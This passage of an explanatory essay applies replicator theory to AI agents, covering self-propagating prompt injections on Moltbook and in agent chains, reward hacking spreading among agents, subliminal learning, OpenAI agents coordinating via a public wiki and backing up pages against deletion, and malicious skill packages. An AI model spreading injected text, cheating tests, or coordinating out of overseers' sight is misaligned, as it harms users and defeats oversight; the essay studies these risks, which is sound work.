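Even so, they add to the chain experiment because OpenAI's agents had ordinary office work from a user, such as answering an email or making a spreadsheet, and met the text in the material they were working on. Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents mostly had nothing else to do, and received the text in a conversation with another agent. OpenAI has since made self-copying one of the goals GPT-Red pursues when it helps train new models.

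Figures for ordinary prompt injection suggest how often the second half might succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in emails, files and similar material succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time against the three GPT-5.6 models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a rate of 2.87% for the newer GPT-6 Sol. If every success also produced a copy, a host would need to reach between 27 and 35 new agents to infect one on average. The true number could be higher, because these attacks didn't have to copy themselves, or lower for systems that run weaker models. An agent that writes to a long mailing list could reach that many readers in one message.

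### Evidence from real use

*AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) describes Håkon Måløy's demonstration that Microsoft's Copilot for Word, a product already on sale, may follow hidden instructions in a source document and copy them into the document it is helping to write. The new document can then affect a later one, even if the original is no longer present. Someone still has to choose the affected document as source material, so the instructions spread only as fast as people reuse each other's files. PromptRiskDB, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists Morris II as an exercise in its entry for self-replicating prompts.

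Most of the evidence about real agents comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw and read each other's posts without a person checking them first. Fortune (2026) reported that malicious instructions could spread there on a mass scale, and quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus warning of "chatbot transmitted disease".

In *Risk Assessment Report*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) collected 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January and found that 506 of them (2.6%) contained instructions aimed at the agents reading them. Their count is the most widely repeated number, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites it alongside a warning that a single injection could spread through the entire network.

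The count doesn't support that warning. It includes attempts to influence agents whether or not any agent complied, and most of the text it describes was not designed to copy itself. One account posted 60 of the 506 posts, nearly all duplicates, asking agents to upvote its posts and follow certain accounts. An agent that obeyed might have brought the post to more readers, but it wouldn't have made another copy. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), which covers Moltbook up to 5 February, used text patterns to search for seven kinds of attack, none of which was self-copying.

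Posts on Moltbook could influence the agents that read them. The Decoder reports that researchers at Zenity Labs, a security firm, published posts with a link to a website they controlled, and within a week more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints had visited it. The researchers deliberately asked for nothing more harmful than the visit. These visits were all first hops, because the agents were responding to the researchers' own posts, so they don't show that any agent passed the text on to another. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* also describes other people's posts that appear to target agents.

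To look for later hops, Papadopoulos and colleagues started with about 1.4 million Moltbook posts from before 18 March 2026 and removed a spam campaign, which left 700,000. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed these to about 2,000 posts in which some 400 authors seemed to be trying to start something like a mind virus. That is about 0.3% of the 700,000, much less than the 2.6% in the earlier count, though the two samples cover different periods. The researchers then searched for related posts with the same links, distinctive words or whole phrases, or with a similar meaning.

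Several groups of posts looked like outbreaks until the researchers checked who had written them and when. In the clearest case, seven accounts posted the same text at matching intervals, inviting agents to post in one section of the site and to repeat the invitation. Other agents joined in, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts stopped.

This timing matters because a text with a reproduction number above one should keep spreading without its original source. Below one, it can still produce a few copies. If the number were 0.2, each post from the original accounts would lead, on average, to 0.2 copies at the first hop, 0.04 at the second and so on, for a total of a quarter of a copy. Copying at such a rate rises and falls with the activity of the original accounts, as it did here. The researchers found no second hop.

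A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to an exception. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others kept posting for a short time after that agent slowed down. The religion was also popular with people, so some of those other agents may have been following their owners' interests. Its installation command replaced the persona file of an agent that ran it, making it more like conventional malware, but fewer than ten of the posts containing the command came from agents other than the main poster.

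Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that probably no mind virus had spread successfully on Moltbook, despite several attempts. Their search relied on explicit phrases, so it could have missed subtler texts, and public posts can't show what agents wrote in their own files. Tenable, a security company whose observer joined the site in disguise, also saw no sign of bots being compromised in bulk, though the observer found it hard to tell real bots from fake ones and from people.

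A further experiment, in the researchers' local imitation of Moltbook, supports the conclusion. The search methods that had worked in the chain failed to produce a text that spread there, because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and unrelated posts diluted the text's effect. The one moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash, was a hybrid that relied partly on conventional malicious code.

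Moltbook's record offers little reassurance about self-propagating text inside organisations. Any post on Moltbook could reach any agent, so someone who wanted to spread a message could post it many times and had little need for agents to pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect self-propagation to matter more inside organisations, where outsiders can reach only a few agents and the ones with valuable permissions are several hops away.

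### The five tests

Self-propagating text clearly passes the first test in the chain experiment. Newcomers had no access to the original, so the long passages that appeared word for word in their files must have come from the previous host. Identical posts on Moltbook are weaker evidence, because seven accounts under one person's control can all post from the same saved file. Their posts would then be copies of that file rather than of each other.

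The chain also satisfies the second test, because a newcomer could get the text only from the agent it met. If that agent had dropped a sentence, the newcomer received the shorter version and could pass on only that. Most copying errors break a computer virus, but a reworded sentence usually still makes sense, so new variants can appear without anyone editing the text.

Such variants affect how often copying happens. When a language model rewrote the ideological texts for the coding team in another style, while trying to keep the idea the same, most of the new versions spread less well. Surroundings also mattered, as they did for Spiegelman's RNA. When the researchers moved texts from the coding team to the chain, two failed at the first agent, the whale text lasted only a few hops, and three completed all ten but lost much of their ideology. In longer runs of the chain, Papadopoulos and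 colleagues found some evidence that the texts were adapting through selection. The original search, by contrast, resembled selective breeding, because the researchers' scoring decided which versions survived. Outside the laboratory, there is hardly any evidence bearing on the third test, since selection among copies needs lines that last longer than one hop.

The answer to the fourth test depends on the system. In the chain, the agent copied the text, with the model writing it out and the scaffold delivering it. In Word, Copilot writes the hidden instructions into a new document after a person supplies an affected document as source material. In either case, a model that refused to repeat the text would stop it from spreading. If a shared memory stores incoming text word for word, software can copy the text whether or not the model would have repeated it.

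The fifth test, for the interactor, gives a different result for each half of a hop. The interactor is the message when a newcomer receives it, and the infected agent when the text has to be sent on. A newcomer tends to accept or reject a message as a whole. Haiku 4.5 turned down openly harmful ideologies together with the requests to pass them on, and Sonnet 4.6 turned down harmless actions because they came with a request to pass them on. Whether an infected agent passes the text on properly depends on everything else about that agent, including its model, its other instructions and its task. Both halves mattered about equally in the chain, where 23% of meetings involving hosts with the text in their persona file failed because the host didn't pass it on properly and 22% because the newcomer didn't take it up.

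## Content passed on by rewording or imitation

Agents in the mind-virus chain copied the action texts almost word for word but often reworded the ideological texts. Habits can spread with even less copying. An agent that sees a teammate cheat on a test may cheat too by writing its own code, and a model can acquire another model's preference for cats by training on lists of numbers. In all these cases, later hosts resemble earlier ones, but it is harder to say what passed between them.

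### Chains in which the message faded

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the ideological texts through chains of up to ten hops. They counted a newcomer as infected if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if that was no longer the original ideology. They measured the ideology separately, by asking infected agents questions that invited them to express it. One question about AI welfare, for example, came from a supposed user who wanted advice on shutting down some outdated AI agents. A language model scored the answers from 0 (no sign of the ideology) to 2 (a clear display).

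In some chains, the score fell over successive hops while the infection rate held steady. A text on AI welfare started with a stance on AI rights, but by the late hops it kept only the practice of treating the next agent as a real mind. A text on American dominance became a note about how much agents depend on a certain kind of processor and operating system.

The researchers give two reasons why the ideology changed as it spread. Newcomers started with OpenClaw's default persona file and were often reluctant to overwrite it, so the ideology merged with the file's advice on being helpful. Agents also condensed the message as they retold it, which tended to make it more acceptable to other agents.

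The request to pass the text on outlasted the ideology, which could happen even if agents copied both equally faithfully. Suppose each newly infected agent has a one-in-five chance of losing the ideology and an independent, equal chance of losing the request. After ten hops, only about 11% of the surviving lines (0.8^10) still carry the ideology. All of them still carry the request, because an agent that loses it infects nobody. Selection therefore preserves the request but not an ideology that doesn't affect the spread.

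When the researchers selected for the ideology as well, by keeping texts that preserved it over two hops, they found some texts that kept it mostly intact for ten hops. Many others preserved it over two hops but lost it in longer chains.

### Copying or rebuilding

People who study human culture have argued about the same problem since Dawkins proposed in *The Selfish Gene* that culture has replicators too. He called them memes and gave tunes as one example.

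The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that people rebuild most of what they learn from others instead of copying it. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that very similar items can form a causal chain even if none of them inherited its form from the one before.

Suppose one of the charity's letters is signed "With thnaks from the river team". An agent elsewhere that borrows the phrase will probably write "thanks". The correct spelling comes from what its model learned in training, and the letter only prompted the agent to use the word. Someone who compared many such letters might conclude that agents copy the phrase perfectly, when they actually correct it. For Sperber, a stable tradition therefore does not prove faithful copying, because the stability itself needs explaining.

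An attractor is a form that successive versions tend to move towards, as the misspelt phrase moves towards the correct one. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguish three kinds of model, each a special case of the one before. In an evolutionary model, the mix of items in a population changes over time. In a selectional model, it changes because some items leave more descendants than others. In a replicative model, those descendants are also copies. They regard cultural attraction as evolutionary but "only selectional under certain circumstances".

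Supporters of this view point to how people learn from each other. Morin (2016) argues in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that people pass on culture mainly through argument, deliberate communication and decisions about whom to trust, none of which has to aim at faithful copying. The anthropologist Scott Atran writes in *The Trouble with Memes* that faithful transmission is the exception, and that the endless variants people produce still follow common patterns.

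The pull towards an attractor doesn't have to come from the mind. Acerbi and Mesoudi stress in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* that anything that makes some changes more likely than others can create an attractor. For AI agents, that would include a default persona file. The idea is so broad that it can cover any cultural change. Identifying an attractor after a change has happened therefore explains little unless it also predicts which way the next version will change.

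Dawkins answered objections like Sperber's by arguing that people may copy the instructions for making something instead of the finished thing. A child who learns to fold a paper boat copies the steps, so a crooked fold in the teacher's boat doesn't reappear in the child's. Sperber answered that the child has to work out which folds the teacher intended, using knowledge the teacher never passed on. In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Gil-White faults both sides for assuming that Darwinian explanation requires replication. Selection can also work alongside attractors, because even if retelling turns every version into one of a few standard forms, some of those forms may spread faster than others.

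The fading ideologies mostly support Sperber's account. Random copying errors would have changed the texts in all directions, but these texts moved towards the default persona file and towards views that agents readily accept. The texts that agents copied word for word fit Dawkins's account better, because they were sets of instructions and the hosts added little to them.

The themes of the texts are further evidence of attraction. Many of the texts from the automated search dwelt on consciousness and persistence, whatever cause they promoted. To test whether selection was responsible, Papadopoulos and colleagues had the same model write new texts without any selection. These themes appeared in 96% of the new texts and 99% of the selected ones, so they came largely from the model. The model's instructions also contributed. When the researchers reworded the instructions, partly to remove mentions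 of agents losing their context, the figure for new texts fell to 53%.

### Cheating after seeing a teammate cheat

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick it up from one another. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running six frontier models. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and analysis in writing beforehand.

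Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to the tests and passed the faulty one.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of Luna agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

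Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The agents clearly influenced each other, but they didn't pass on code. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. Agents seem to have taken the record partly as permission to cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a team with an empty record and no such statement. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat reduced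 cheating from 96% to 68%.

Permission can't explain all of the imitation, because 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record cheated too, even though an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of the 172 cheats. The submissions in the networks had no labels. No correct solution could pass the faulty test, so agents also learned from a teammate's cheat that a different kind of solution would work.

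Sperber's account fits the effect of permission well, because the models could already cheat and the record only prompted them to do it. To show that agents inherit a particular way of cheating, an experimenter would have to plant several kinds of cheat and check whether each agent used the kind it had seen. Vaid reports no such comparison. Agents took up cheats written by other agents more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 against 11 of 84), so some versions are more likely to spread than others.

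The habit also depended on what the agent still had in its context. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and all 84 that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna were more susceptible, but warnings reduced their cheating. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 if one honest teammate posted a warning, and 2 if two did. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

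### Traits in unrelated-looking data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through training data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before.

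*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found this works as long as teacher and student share a base model, the trained model both were made from. Their explanation is that when the two start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's output moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models, mainly from the Pythia family. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, then counted how many of the other students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every control did.

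| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these shares is above chance. Other results on transfer between different models are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a Qwen and an OLMo model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named cats in a few percent of its answers, while a Qwen student did so in 57 to 80%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skill at counting letters passed from a Qwen teacher to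 a Qwen student but not to a Nemotron student. Transfer thus doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but most of the effect depends on one.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it usually weakened or vanished when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing, and that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues did get a transfer by training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

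At least part of the trait passes through the overall statistics of the data, so no particular list of numbers has to survive. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models and 5 to 36% in larger OLMo models.

Subliminal learning can affect a deployed system only if a developer trains its model on another model's output. The agents in Vaid's experiments, by contrast, influenced each other without any change to their weights.

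### A preference attached to a number

A related effect can occur between agents in conversation. Telling a model to love a certain three-digit number can make it favour a certain animal. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the first of six agents such a number and told it to spread its preference along the chain. They then asked every agent for its favourite animal. They excluded the conversations, under 1%, in which an agent had mentioned the target animal.

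With numbers chosen to favour lions, the first agent named lions on average 427 times as often as the model normally does, and the sixth about 3 times as often. These figures overstate the effect, because talking about any number can change the answers. Compared with random numbers, the first agent named lions about 20 times as often and the sixth about twice as often. By the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

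The agents openly passed on their liking for the number, and each model supplied the animal from its own associations. These associations differ between models, so in a mixed group every agent might come to like the number, but only agents running a model that associates the number with lions would also come to favour lions.

Someone reading the messages would therefore see the number but not the animal. Similarly, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that in small simulated networks, many changes in agents' beliefs did not show in the wording of their messages.

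### Notes on a shared wiki

Agents can also influence later agents by changing a place that all of them visit. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was training wrote thousands of notes on DSEwiki, a wiki for German software developers. Later agents read the notes, used them in their own timed research tasks and added to them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports a total of roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

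Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a moderator began removing the posts on 2 June. Activity then surged, with about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and some agents backed up pages that might be deleted. The editing stopped on 22 June, then briefly resumed in July. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents used the wiki to coordinate.

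Most of these notes stayed in place rather than moving from host to host. Successive agents read and changed the same page, so later agents inherited a changed environment, much as young beavers inherit a dam. The backup pages were true copies and could outlast the originals.

Willison does not settle how so many agents came to use the same wiki, but mentions their training as a possible reason. If training had rewarded agents for visiting it, the habit would have been in their shared weights, and an agent could have had it without reading any notes.

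### Which cases have a replicator

Hull's definition requires a replicator to pass on its structure largely intact, but inherited likeness requires only that later hosts resemble the hosts that influenced them more than they resemble other hosts.

| Case | Replicator | Other likeness between hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded ideological texts | The request to pass the text on | The ideology, which fades |
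| Cheating in teams | None shown | The practice of cheating |
| Subliminal learning | None | A preference or skill |
| Number and animal | The stated liking for the number | The liking for the animal |
| Shared wiki | Pages that agents copied | Habits learned from the notes |

A request that is reworded as it spreads counts as a replicator only if its copies are compared by meaning, since the wording may change at every hop. In Weckbecker and colleagues' chain, the liking for an animal is an effect of the number the agents pass on, much as a dark wing is an effect of a moth's gene. The liking appears only in a model that connects the number with the animal, and agents can't pass it on separately through their messages about the number.

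Subliminal learning is the clearest case of inheritance without a replicator. Students resemble their own teacher, and comparison with control students shows that the resemblance comes from the teacher's data. But the trait doesn't appear in that data, and the numbers in it can change. Godfrey-Smith's argument implies that selection could still act on such traits, for example if developers preferred to train on the output of teachers that had them. None of these experiments tested that.

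Cheating is the weakest candidate for a unit of selection, because agents may have been responding to permission as much as to each other's methods. It also didn't last long enough in Vaid's networks for selection to build on it. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

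## Agent scaffolds and the instruction files they load

Unlike the cheating in Vaid's networks, text in an instruction file can last a long time because the scaffold reloads the file at the start of every session. People, programs and agents copy the file, but the scaffold's loading rule determines whether the model reads the copy without having to look for it.

### Where a host keeps the text

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chain experiment, a text could outlast a session only in its host agent's files. Each agent had a persona file, which the scaffold loaded into the system prompt, and a memory file, which the agent had to open with a tool. Agents could also create other files. Hosts that kept the text outside the persona file were much worse at spreading it.

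| Where the host kept the text | Share of later hosts' meetings | Newcomer infected | Host didn't pass it on properly | Newcomer didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona file, loaded at start-up | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Hosts with the text in other files mostly failed to spread it because they never tried. Their system prompts didn't contain the text when the session started, and they often missed or ignored the copy on disk. When they did pass it on, about half of the newcomers took it up, compared with about 70% for the other hosts. If they had passed it on as often as the others, they would have infected roughly 40% of newcomers instead of 17%, or about one in six.

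These figures may overstate the effect of the loading rule, because the agents chose where to store the text. An agent that put it in a side file may have been less convinced by it. Text can also spread without a loaded file. Claude Haiku 4.5 was reluctant to change its persona file for the ideological texts, which spread instead through extra files that agents shared word for word. But the self-propagating attack in Zhang, Wei and colleagues' *AgentWorm* (2026), first titled *ClawWorm*, also depended on files that the agent's software loads at start-up.

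### Germ line and body

In the nineteenth century, the biologist August Weismann divided an animal's cells into two kinds. Germ-line cells produce eggs and sperm, so changes in their genes can reach the next generation. The other cells make up the body, and changes in them end with the animal, which is why a gardener's calluses don't pass to a child. *Broadening Ontologization Design* (2025) applies this division to computer systems, where data is passed on but the structure that holds it is not. The paper warns that this is a simplification, as Weismann's was.

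The mathematician John von Neumann built a similar division into his design for a machine that reproduces itself. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains that one part of the machine copies a description and another part builds the new machine from it. Because the builder works from the description, the offspring inherits changes to the description but not damage to the parent machine.

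An instruction file resembles the description, and a session resembles the machine built from it. This is why the river team's sign-off outlasted the chat only once it was in the file. The comparison also fits the storage result. The scaffold doesn't build the next session from text in other files, so that text usually has no effect on the session.

The comparison fails where agents can rewrite the file. Unless the owner has made the file read-only, something an agent reads may become one of its standing instructions within hours. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the inheritance of agents' memories Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. It warns that such memories can carry details about an agent's earlier users to successors that serve other people.

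Rewriting can also remove a text. When Papadopoulos and colleagues warned newcomers about self-spreading ideas, many of the newcomers persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its own persona file. In Weismann's scheme, changes to the body cannot correct the germ line in this way.

The comparison fits even less well when the text passes to another host. In the chain, the "body" copied the text at both ends and could change it each time. The comparison fits much better when version control delivers an instruction file to a colleague, because no model has to read or rewrite the file on the way.

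A new session usually replaces the one before, so it isn't quite an offspring. After a hundred sessions in a row, there is still one agent with one copy of the file. In Dawkins's terms, reloading the file adds to the text's longevity but not directly to its fecundity, though it does give the host more chances to pass the text on.

### Skill packages

An agent skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of eleven agents, nearly all for programming, and found that nine supported skills.

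At start-up, the scaffold loads an instruction file in full but only a short description of each skill. The model loads the rest of a skill if its description seems to match the task. For a skill to spread and have an effect, a person has to copy its folder and a model has to select it.

Skills have no standard package manager, so developers reuse them by copying folders between projects. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub projects in July 2026. Of these, 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection.

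Many other copies contain changes. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, built a program to detect altered copies and ran it on 137,470 skills from a marketplace. Only 14.6% were exact duplicates, but 66.8% closely matched at least one other skill, and in 95.3% of the matching pairs the two skills had different authors. Some accounts republish other people's skills in bulk, but that doesn't explain most of the matches, since 56.1% of skills still had a close match without the ten most prolific accounts.

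A close match does not prove copying, because two people may write similar instructions for the same task. In some cases, though, the copying is clear. One author reorganised another's security testing skill so thoroughly that none of the original's 26 code blocks remained in the main file, but left the original author's name in the header.

People don't always copy a skill whole. In January 2026, a campaign called ClawHavoc distributed more than 1,200 malicious skills to OpenClaw users. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that 22 skills in their collection carried the campaign's malware, then looked for close relatives. Most of the relatives had the same useful instructions without the malicious code, and only three retained it. The useful instructions and the malware therefore have different histories, and counting everything that resembles a malicious skill would greatly exaggerate how far the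 malware had spread.

### Instruction files and the five tests

Instruction files and skills pass the first two tests. Version control and folder copying reproduce them exactly, and later copies inherit any edits. For example, one altered version of a spreadsheet skill has about 2,700 extra characters, including an instruction to load another of its new owner's files. Anyone who copies that version also gets the added text.

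There is much less evidence on the third test, whether such differences affect how often people copy a file. Zhu and colleagues compared the length, amount of code and coverage of instructions of skills that share a name. For 67% of these skills, another version scored at least as high on all three measures and higher on at least one. This is only weak evidence that people don't select strongly for completeness, because a longer skill isn't necessarily better and an old copy can stay online for years unused. Counts of stored files show what people once copied, which may differ from what agents now load.

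People, version control and agents all copy the text that scaffolds load, and so do programs that move files between competing products. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for instance, has an importer that converts a user's Claude Code sessions and offers to translate the settings. The text can therefore outlast the scaffold it was written for.

Vendors also distribute system instructions directly. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex receives its prompts from OpenAI's servers, with different prompts for different models. The copies all come from one source and normally aren't copied again, so in Dawkins's terms they are dead ends. A change to a copy on a user's computer would affect only that user, while OpenAI can change the prompt for everyone.

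The interactor depends on how the copying happens. A person who downloads a project accepts or rejects it as a whole, including any instructions they haven't read. Within a session, a model can follow one line of an instruction file and ignore the next, so a single line can succeed or fail on its own. When agents pass the text on in messages, the infected agent is the interactor for the sending half of the hop, as in the chain.

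### Forks, templates and borrowed designs

People copy scaffolds as they copy other software. Programmers who fork a project make a separate copy and develop it independently. (Claude Code uses "fork" differently, to mean a sub-agent.) A template, such as the charity's set-up, is meant to be copied and adapted. Forks and templates both produce lineages, because anyone who copies an adapted version also gets its changes.

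Developers also borrow parts and ideas from scaffolds they haven't forked. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight agents in April and July 2026. In April, most similarities looked like independent inventions, but by July the code showed clear signs of borrowing. Codex used exactly the same names as Claude Code for the events that trigger hooks, and comments in the code of an agent called Hermes credited features to four other agents.

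Much of this borrowing is closer to Sperber's rebuilding than to copying. Claude Code and Codex are written in different programming languages, so a developer who wants to bring a feature from one to the other has to rewrite it. The names of the hook events carried over unchanged, which makes them replicators in Hull's sense, but the software behind them may have little structure in common.

Operators select among the versions. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes this selection for an agent behind a digital avatar on TaoLive, a livestreaming service. The model stayed fixed while AI tools proposed changes to the skills, prompts, hooks and tools around it. After each round of testing, a developer decided whether to adopt the new version. The first new version raised accuracy from 82.4 to 92.1 but lowered the effectiveness score to 84.2. The second brought both scores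 to nearly 93. The next two added rules for rare cases and made one or both scores worse, so the developer kept the second.

The developer selects in the same sense as a breeder does, because their choice determines which version later versions start from. But they can select only for what the tests measure and whatever else they happen to notice.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) automated the cycle of change and selection. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests the changes instead.

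The system starts with one coding agent that has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. A program keeps an archive of agents and picks one as a parent, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines records of its own performance, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code, without changing the model's weights. The program then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

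After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, another run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included giving the agent finer control over editing and having it make several attempts before choosing the best.

The archive mattered because a good agent can descend from a poor one. Twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, an agent scored lower than its parent. A comparison run that always continued from the newest working agent had more trouble recovering from bad changes and produced worse results. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, selects by a measure for whole clades, meaning an agent and all its descendants.

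The 2025 scores are now out of date. In August 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) reported that changing only the scaffold raised a small Qwen model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though part of that score is due to the stronger model.

Liu and colleagues also let an agent learn from another lineage, a process they call hybridisation. The agent gets a record of how an agent from that lineage approached the same task, works out what was useful and writes its own version. No code moves between the two, so this is more like Vaid's agents imitating a teammate than two parents' genes combining.

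Scaffold changes don't always help. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that of nine lines of scaffolds, five improved and three gained nothing. By contrast, scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark in *Self-Harness* (2026), which accepted a change only if it didn't make test results worse. Some improvements are narrow. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evolved scaffold raised the average score by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop it, by 0.06 on similar tasks and by 0.03 on similar tasks with another model, with no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

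Selection can also favour scaffolds that score well without being better in general. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe an unrestricted search that produced the highest score on its development tasks but almost no gain elsewhere, and more than doubled the text processed per task. They also warn that a search can favour scaffolds that cheat, for example by finding the answer in a project's history.

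### Scaffolds and the five tests

Scaffolds pass the first three tests in these experiments. Each new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine was an edited copy of its parent, any offspring inherited the edits, and agents with better scores were more likely to become parents. Forks and templates also pass the first two tests outside the laboratory. The TaoLive case suggests they can pass the third, but it covers only one line of versions in one organisation and doesn't show how often operators elsewhere copy the better scaffold.

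Scaffolds depend on people or other programs to copy them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent wrote the changes, but the researchers' program, which the agents couldn't alter, chose the parents and decided which offspring to keep. People and version control systems copy ordinary scaffolds. Unlike a self-propagating text, which can gain new hosts without anyone wanting it, a scaffold normally spreads because someone has decided to use it.

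The fifth test is harder, partly because many experiments define the scaffold broadly, as *RRSI* (2026) does, and change software and text at the same time. Selection then keeps or drops the software and text together. Lin and colleagues, cited by Barbaste and colleagues, tested the parts of an evolved scaffold separately. The tools, the long-term memory and the software between the model and its tools each raised the score by 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points, while the system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3 points. An operator who adopted the whole scaffold for its good results would also have copied the prompt that lowered the score.

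### Interactor or environment

A scaffold can't solve a task without a model, so a test score reflects both. Zhang and colleagues show how much this matters by testing the original scaffold and the best one from the SWE-bench run with two models that weren't used in that run.

| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
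| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |

The new scaffold helped both models, but the one that had been weaker gained four times as much as the other and overtook it. Shah and Kathrotia report similar reversals across many systems, and some scaffolds that suit one model make another perform worse. They also found that different models starting from the same scaffold developed different improvements, each suited to the mistakes that model tended to make.

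When operators select scaffolds, the interactor is therefore the whole agent, and the replicator is the scaffold's code. The scaffold and the model are both parts of the interactor, but if every competing version uses the same model, selection can act only on the differences between scaffolds.

For a text that agents pass on in messages, the scaffold is better seen as part of the environment. The receiving agent's scaffold existed before the text arrived, and spreading the text does not copy the scaffold. The scaffold's loading rule still has a large effect on whether the text spreads, much as soot on trees affected which color of peppered moth became common.

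The charity's template combines both cases. When another organisation downloads it, the sign-off and the scaffold are copied together because someone wanted the whole set-up, so the template is the interactor for both. If one of the new agents later persuades an agent elsewhere to adopt the sign-off, only the sign-off is copied, and the other agent's scaffold is part of the environment in which the sign-off has to survive.

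## Prompts and personas passed on by people

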